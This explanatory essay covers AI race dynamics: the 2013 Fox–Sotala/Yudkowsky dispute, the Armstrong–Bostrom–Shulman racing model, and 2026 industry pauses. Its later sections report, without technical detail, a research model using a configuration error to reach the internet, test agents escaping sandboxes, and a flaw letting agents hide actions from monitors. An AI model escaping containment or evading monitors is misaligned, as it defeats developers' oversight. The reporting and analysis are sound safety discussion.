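Proofs and careful testing take time, so a company that insists on either may lose to a rival that doesn't. People who say AI companies are taking too much risk could therefore mean that emergent methods are riskier than writing rules or working from a theory, even for developers who take their time. Or they could mean that developers who hurry take more risk whatever method they use.

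The two claims are easy to confuse in 2026 because the developers in the biggest hurry all train neural networks. Suppose the chance of a disaster were as follows, using invented numbers.

| | Careful developer | Hurried developer |
|---|---|---|
| Written rules | 1% | 5% |
| Training | 2% | 10% |

If haste multiplied the risk by five and training a system rather than writing it by hand doubled it, a hurried trained system would be ten times as risky as a careful hand-written one. Someone who compared only those two systems might blame the method, even though haste raised the risk more. These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones.

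Haste may also do more harm with one method than with another. A team that rushes hand-written rules usually ends up with a weak system because it has left most of the rules out, whereas a team that rushes a large training run may still get a very capable system that it has barely tested. Developers have to leave much of the testing until a model is trained, so a rushed release takes away the time they need most.

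### The dispute of 2013

Fox and Sotala raised the problem of speed in their 2013 criticism of MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute. As they understood it, the institute planned to develop a complete theory of safe AGI and then build such a system before anyone else did. They thought a team willing to use any heuristic that worked would have a decisive lead over a team that relied on pure theory. They expected messy designs like OpenCog to come first, so they wanted researchers to prepare imperfect safety measures for those designs, such as ways to confine a system while it was still weak.

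They illustrated the choice with rough numbers. One strategy has a 10% chance of achieving complete safety. Another has a 40% chance of producing measures that are 40% likely to work, for a 16% chance overall. They also thought researchers could pursue both.

Fox and Sotala added that a theory wouldn't remove the need for such measures, because a working program would need shortcuts that the theory didn't cover, and the proof of safety might contain a mistake. In the comments, a cryptography research assistant who otherwise sided with Yudkowsky gave an example of such a mistake, a theorem published in a major journal that turned out to be false when a student tried to implement it.

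Yudkowsky replied that he had heard many safety ideas whose inventors gave them a 40% chance of working, and that none of them had any chance. He reasoned partly that small risks add up over a billion changes. He also argued that people satisfied with 40% stop thinking before they discover why their design fails, and that they would find the flaw if they demanded more. He advised researchers to pick one part of the problem and solve it in a way that let them know they had solved it.

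He did accept some fallback measures, such as an alarm that stops an AI when it starts looking for ways to deceive its programmers. But he thought an alarm was useful only as a sign that the programmers should abandon the design. He expected careless developers to correct the fault instead and then announce that the AI was back on track.

Much of the dispute depended on how fast an AGI would improve itself. Fox and Sotala accepted that if the first AGI was certain to become superintelligent almost immediately, pure theory might be worth trying even with a small chance of success, but they didn't think anyone knew that this would happen. If progress was slower, people could use early AGIs to study safety.

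Fox and Sotala have been right so far about which kind of method would lead, though the leading systems are large neural networks rather than OpenCog. Nobody has a provably safe design for AGI. People have had several years to study and correct capable models, and have begun to use some models to correct faults in others, so Yudkowsky's claim that added safety measures have no chance looks too strong for the systems of 2026. But he was talking about an AI that rewrites itself until people can no longer control it, and nobody has tested safety measures on such a system.

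Yudkowsky has since changed his strategy. In 2010 he and his colleagues thought a global treaty restricting AI would be hard to enforce, because AI offered large benefits and competitive advantages. That was one of their reasons for trying to build Friendly AI. By 2025, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Soares wanted everyone to stop trying to build superhuman AI. He seems to have accepted that careful theorists won't build AGI first, but not that imperfect safety measures would be enough.

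### A model of the race

Yudkowsky and colleagues also warned in 2010 of an arms race in which the competitor most willing to give up safety for speed might win. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models such a race mathematically. Each team has a capability $c$ and chooses a level of safety $s$ between 0 and 1. The team with the highest $c-s$ builds the first AGI. A disaster then follows with probability $1-s$, where $s$ is the winner's level of safety.

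Suppose one team has a capability of 0.6 and chooses a safety of 0.9, while its rival has a capability of 0.5 and chooses a safety of 0.5. Subtracting safety from capability gives scores of −0.3 and 0, so the less capable team wins. The chance of disaster is 50%, compared with 10% if the careful team had won. The careful team could win by cutting its safety to just below 0.6, but then its rival would have a reason to cut further. Armstrong and colleagues calculated the Nash equilibrium, the point where this process stops because no team can do better by changing only its own safety.

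The stopping point depends on how much the teams dislike losing to each other. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at $1-e$, where $e$ is the level of enmity. If $e$ is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose both teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by $\Delta$. To overtake a leader with safety $s$, the second team has to reduce its own safety to just below $s-\Delta$, which is then its chance of success. If it stays behind, it has a chance $s$ of getting an outcome worth $1-e$. It therefore has no reason to overtake if

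$$s(1-e)\ge s-\Delta,\qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad s\le\frac{\Delta}{e}$$

The leader can choose a safety level of up to $\Delta/e$, capped at 1, and still win. In the example above the lead is 0.1, so with an enmity of 1 the leader can choose a safety level of at most 0.1. The more capable team wins, but with a 90% chance of disaster. If the enmity is 0.5, the chance is 80%. If the enmity is 0.1 or less, the leader can take every precaution and still win.

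Armstrong and colleagues then calculated the average risk when capabilities are random. If each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, their formulas give the following chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
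| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Lower enmity always reduces the risk, and more teams usually increase it. But more teams can reduce the risk when capability matters much more than safety in deciding the winner and each team knows only its own capability. If capabilities range from 0 to 4 and the enmity is 0.5, the risk is 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

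Surprisingly, the risk is lowest when teams don't even know their own capabilities, because a team that finds out it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to take larger risks. Supporters of independent tests of AI models want them partly so that the public knows what the models can do, but publishing the results also lets each company see how close its rivals are, which could encourage larger risks. Armstrong and colleagues thought secrecy might sometimes help, but warned that it could make it harder for teams to trust each other enough to reach an agreement.

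### The price of safety

In this model, safety always slows a team down. Each extra unit of safety costs a full unit of capability. A more general version would multiply safety by a price $k$, so that the team with the highest $c-ks$ wins. The careful team in the example then beats its rival if

$$0.6-0.9k>0.5-0.5k,\qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad k<0.25$$

In the original model, if safety precautions slowed teams down only a fifth as much, the effect would be the same as letting capabilities range from 0 to 5. For two teams with an enmity of 1 that know each other's capabilities, this cuts the chance of disaster from 67% to 19%.

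But the model can't represent safety work that makes a team faster. The proof of the seL4 kernel, for example, exposed defects that the programmers would probably have had to deal with later. Training a language model to follow instructions makes it easier to control and easier to sell. Taking too few precautions can also delay a team, as OpenAI found when it had to stop training in September 2026.

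Other precautions, such as penalising a network heavily enough to make it readable, may be very expensive. A company that paid for them would soon drop out of the race, so they would protect nobody.

The choice of method affects how much developers in a race gain by taking risks. Armstrong and colleagues suggested steering research towards approaches in which they gain little. By that standard, a method is safer if precautions take little effort, even if the systems it produces are hard to understand. Checking a line of reasoning takes little effort in a logic-based system, but nobody has been able to build one that competes with language models. With neural networks, developers can build powerful systems quickly, and some precautions, such as filtering the training data, take little effort. But developers have no way to know what the system is trying to do, which is the precaution people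 most want.

The model also assumes that every team knows how risky its own project is. Companies disagree about this, and one that thinks its safety is 0.9 when it is 0.5 may cause a disaster without deciding to cut corners.

### The case for building early

Some researchers think it would be a mistake to delay AGI until there is a theory of how to make it safe. Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, doubted that anyone could guarantee the behaviour of a mind far more intelligent than people. They thought a proof would need new mathematics, an exact definition of Friendliness and perhaps a formal description of the physical world. Instead, they proposed nine ways to improve the odds, including teaching an AGI ethics in stages and keeping people closely involved early in its self-improvement.

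One of Goertzel and Pitt's nine proposals was to develop AGI sooner. They argued that the same ideas would lead to slower progress in 2012 than later, because computers and programming tools keep improving. If the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two years, an experiment that takes 32 months now will take one month in ten years. Researchers who start early therefore have time between experiments to revise their ideas about ethics, while those who start late may get from a weak system to a very powerful one before anyone has learned much from the weak one.

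This argument works only if the early work involves the kind of system that eventually succeeds. Goertzel and Pitt were working on OpenCog, and years of experience with it did little to prepare people for language models. The argument also assumes that faster computers would arrive anyway, but successful AI systems have attracted much of the money that now pays for better chips and larger data centres. Starting early may therefore speed up later progress instead of spreading it out.

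They also argued that governments wouldn't ban AGI research. Before a striking breakthrough, which they called an "AGI Sputnik moment", nobody could draw a legal line between AGI and useful everyday software. Afterwards, countries would want the benefits too much to stop. A ban that only some countries obeyed might leave the work to people who cared less about ethics, and inspectors would find secret AI research harder to detect than nuclear tests. Governments have not banned AGI research, though some leading developers are now asking for legal limits.

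Bieger, Thórisson and Wang made a similar case against waiting for theory in *Safe Baby AGI*. They argued that an AGI has to adapt to surroundings its designers didn't foresee, so its behaviour will depend on its experience as well as its design, and a proof about the design can't establish how it will behave. They expected the first AGI to begin like a baby, with little knowledge and few resources. Its developers could then watch what it learned, educate it and stop if they became uncomfortable. They argued that even in the most dramatic predictions, a system doesn't go from harmless to threatening in a single step.

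Bieger and colleagues said an AI could suddenly acquire vast amounts of knowledge once it could both read and use the internet. Language models start at roughly that point. By the time developers begin teaching them how to behave, they already know a lot about hacking and deception. Bieger and colleagues had hoped that an AI would be unlikely to consider using skills that nobody had taught it. The gradual learning they wanted to supervise does happen, but mostly during a training run, before the model has talked with anyone. Developers can test versions saved partway through, which preserves some of the opportunity to supervise that learning.

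### Promises and pauses in 2026

A careful project may also do harm by finishing second. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under its new policy, it would not pause without a significant lead over its competitors. This resembles the leader's position in the racing model, where the size of the lead determines how careful a team can be without being overtaken.

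Suppose a careful company's AGI would have a 5% risk of disaster and its rival's would have a 30% risk, and the careful company has a 60% chance of finishing first. The total risk is 15%. If the careful company pauses, it might cut its own risk to 4% but reduce its chance of finishing first to 50%, which would raise the total risk to 17%.

Every company can use this argument, and each may sincerely believe that its rival is the dangerous one. If both AGIs really have a 15% risk, a pause that cuts one company's risk to 12% and its chance of winning to 50% still lowers the total risk to 13.5%. A policy of pausing only with a comfortable lead therefore depends on companies judging their own safety accurately, although they have a strong financial reason to judge it favourably.

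By August, Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, was comparing the industry to a motor race under a yellow flag, when drivers have to slow down and can't overtake. He pointed out that the companies had no formal agreement to do this. He also mentioned "pacing the frontier", a phrase employees had used as the title of a letter. Amodei took up the phrase in an essay on 12 September, which called for the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. Within nine hours, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, the four biggest AI laboratories had endorsed a slower pace. According to the headline of ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), putting it into practice is harder.

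OpenAI stopped training its most capable models later that month, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The company used the pause to test its defences by having teams of AI agents try to break out. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's finding that agents could escape their restricted environments, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses and resumed training on 1 October. It said it hadn't found an easy route to the internet that agents could use while hiding from its monitors.

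One of the flaws was in Brotli, a widely used program for compressing data. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that Brotli's developers had corrected the source code in February, before anyone knew the fault was a security problem, but hadn't released a new version. METR and Redwood Research had also found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system in an earlier pilot review. One would have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two groups it had since fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this.

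The pause improved OpenAI's security in ways outsiders can partly check, and the Brotli repair protected other companies too. The pause also followed the pattern Yudkowsky had warned about, in which developers detect a problem, correct it and carry on. OpenAI closed escape routes in eleven days, but its account of the pause mostly covers containment and monitoring, and gives little evidence about whether the models had become less inclined to look for a way out.

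Anthropic announced a different kind of pause on 30 November, one that no incident had prompted. It delayed the first and largest stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had moved from improving the models' capabilities to safety and related work, and that more than 100 other employees would follow. Smaller research projects continued, which would make up for some of the delay.

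*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces Amodei's argument that a six-week pause in pretraining is a substantial sacrifice. Amodei wrote that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Six weeks is almost half of a three-month lead, and between an eighth and a quarter of a lead of 6 to 12 months.

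The delay looks smaller beside the speed of Anthropic's recent work. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, METR had estimated a few weeks earlier that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as the year before, largely with the help of AI. At that rate, a six-week delay holds back as much progress as a twelve-week delay would have a year earlier, but safety researchers still working at their old speed gain only six weeks of work. AI helps with safety research too, though perhaps less with the parts whose results are hard to check.

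Anthropic also introduced a 14-day waiting period after it trains a model that advances the state of the art. During this time, the company won't use the new model for research on making later models more capable, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* This gives people a chance to study a model before it helps to build its successor, as Goertzel and Pitt wanted in 2012, although two weeks is a short time to find a fault that nobody has thought to test for.

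### Whether care is enough

These companies all train neural networks, and none of them proposed switching methods. They were betting that haste is the larger problem, or at least the one they can do something about. Amodei (2026) argues this most clearly in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He thinks the risk of losing control of a model depends on how carefully people train it, how well they can see what is happening inside it, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong, so he rejects the idea that building AI carries a fixed chance of disaster.

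There is good evidence for this in current systems. OpenAI reported a hundredfold difference between its models with and without the usual controls, and because the method was the same in both cases, the difference came from precautions. But we can't infer from this how much risk would remain if every developer took every known precaution. Suppose a trained AGI had a 12% chance of causing a disaster, with 4 percentage points coming from haste and 8 from goals that nobody knew how to inspect. Slowing down could remove the 4 points, but it would reduce the other 8 only if researchers used the time to learn something fundamental about how to inspect or choose a system's goals.

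In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi agrees with Amodei that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but thinks Amodei asserts rather than argues that careful work will be enough for much more powerful ones. He also objects to Anthropic's "race to the top" strategy, in which it adopts good practices and presses rivals to copy them, because Anthropic stays close to the front while doing so, which encourages those rivals to build superintelligence faster. He points out that a company could set a good example from second place.

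Amodei doesn't go as far as supporting a complete halt, which he considers "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he expects great benefits from it. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. He and Yudkowsky therefore agree that building AI can be too dangerous to continue, but disagree about whether it already is with present methods.

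### Making rivals slow down too

If every team in the racing model added the same amount of safety, the same team would win and the chance of disaster would fall. But each team would have a reason to break an agreement to do this. Armstrong and colleagues hoped that trust between teams, shared discoveries and joint projects would make such agreements possible. Of the companies' proposals of 30 November, at least Anthropic's relies more on outside enforcement.

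Amodei wants American law to require risk assessments, outside testing and independent evaluators with the same access as employees. The law would also prevent companies from training or releasing models above certain capability levels until their safety had improved to match. On the same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed limits on how far an AI's intelligence could exceed that of people. Companies would have to prove their safeguards before moving up a level. UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, the Chinese version of the earlier article, notes that OpenAI didn't explain what part governments would play or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

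Both plans need a way to measure capability. OpenAI suggested using how well a model predicts the next piece of text, but its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admitted that laboratories calculate this differently and can't easily compare results. Amodei left the thresholds to regulators. Goertzel and Pitt raised this difficulty in 2012, when they doubted that anyone could define AGI clearly enough for a law.

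Other powerful people don't want to slow down. Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, suggested in September that the whole industry didn't need to, though Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns. President Trump was sceptical of the calls to slow down, even though, as Siegler reported in August, the White House was planning to examine the most advanced models before their general release. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, also disagreed with Amodei and Altman. Nvidia sells the chips that other companies use to train their models, so it would lose orders if they trained fewer.

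The companies asking for limits have interests too. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in 2025 of using fear to obtain regulations that would protect it from competitors. According to UA.News, the economist Alex Tabarrok doubts this because companies usually capture their regulators slowly and in private, while the argument about AI is public and most people are wary of the industry. Reed Albergotti, an editor at the news site Semafor, thinks slowing down would help the laboratories financially, since each more powerful model costs far more than the last. Anthropic's shares rose almost 16% on the day it announced its delay. It also received a favourable rating from an analyst and joined a major stock index that day, so the rise doesn't show that investors welcomed the delay.

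Slowing down together may also be illegal, because competitors that agree to produce less may be breaking the law against cartels. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether companies could legally do it. A company can pause by itself and lose part of its lead, as Anthropic did, but it may need a government's permission to ask its rivals to do the same.
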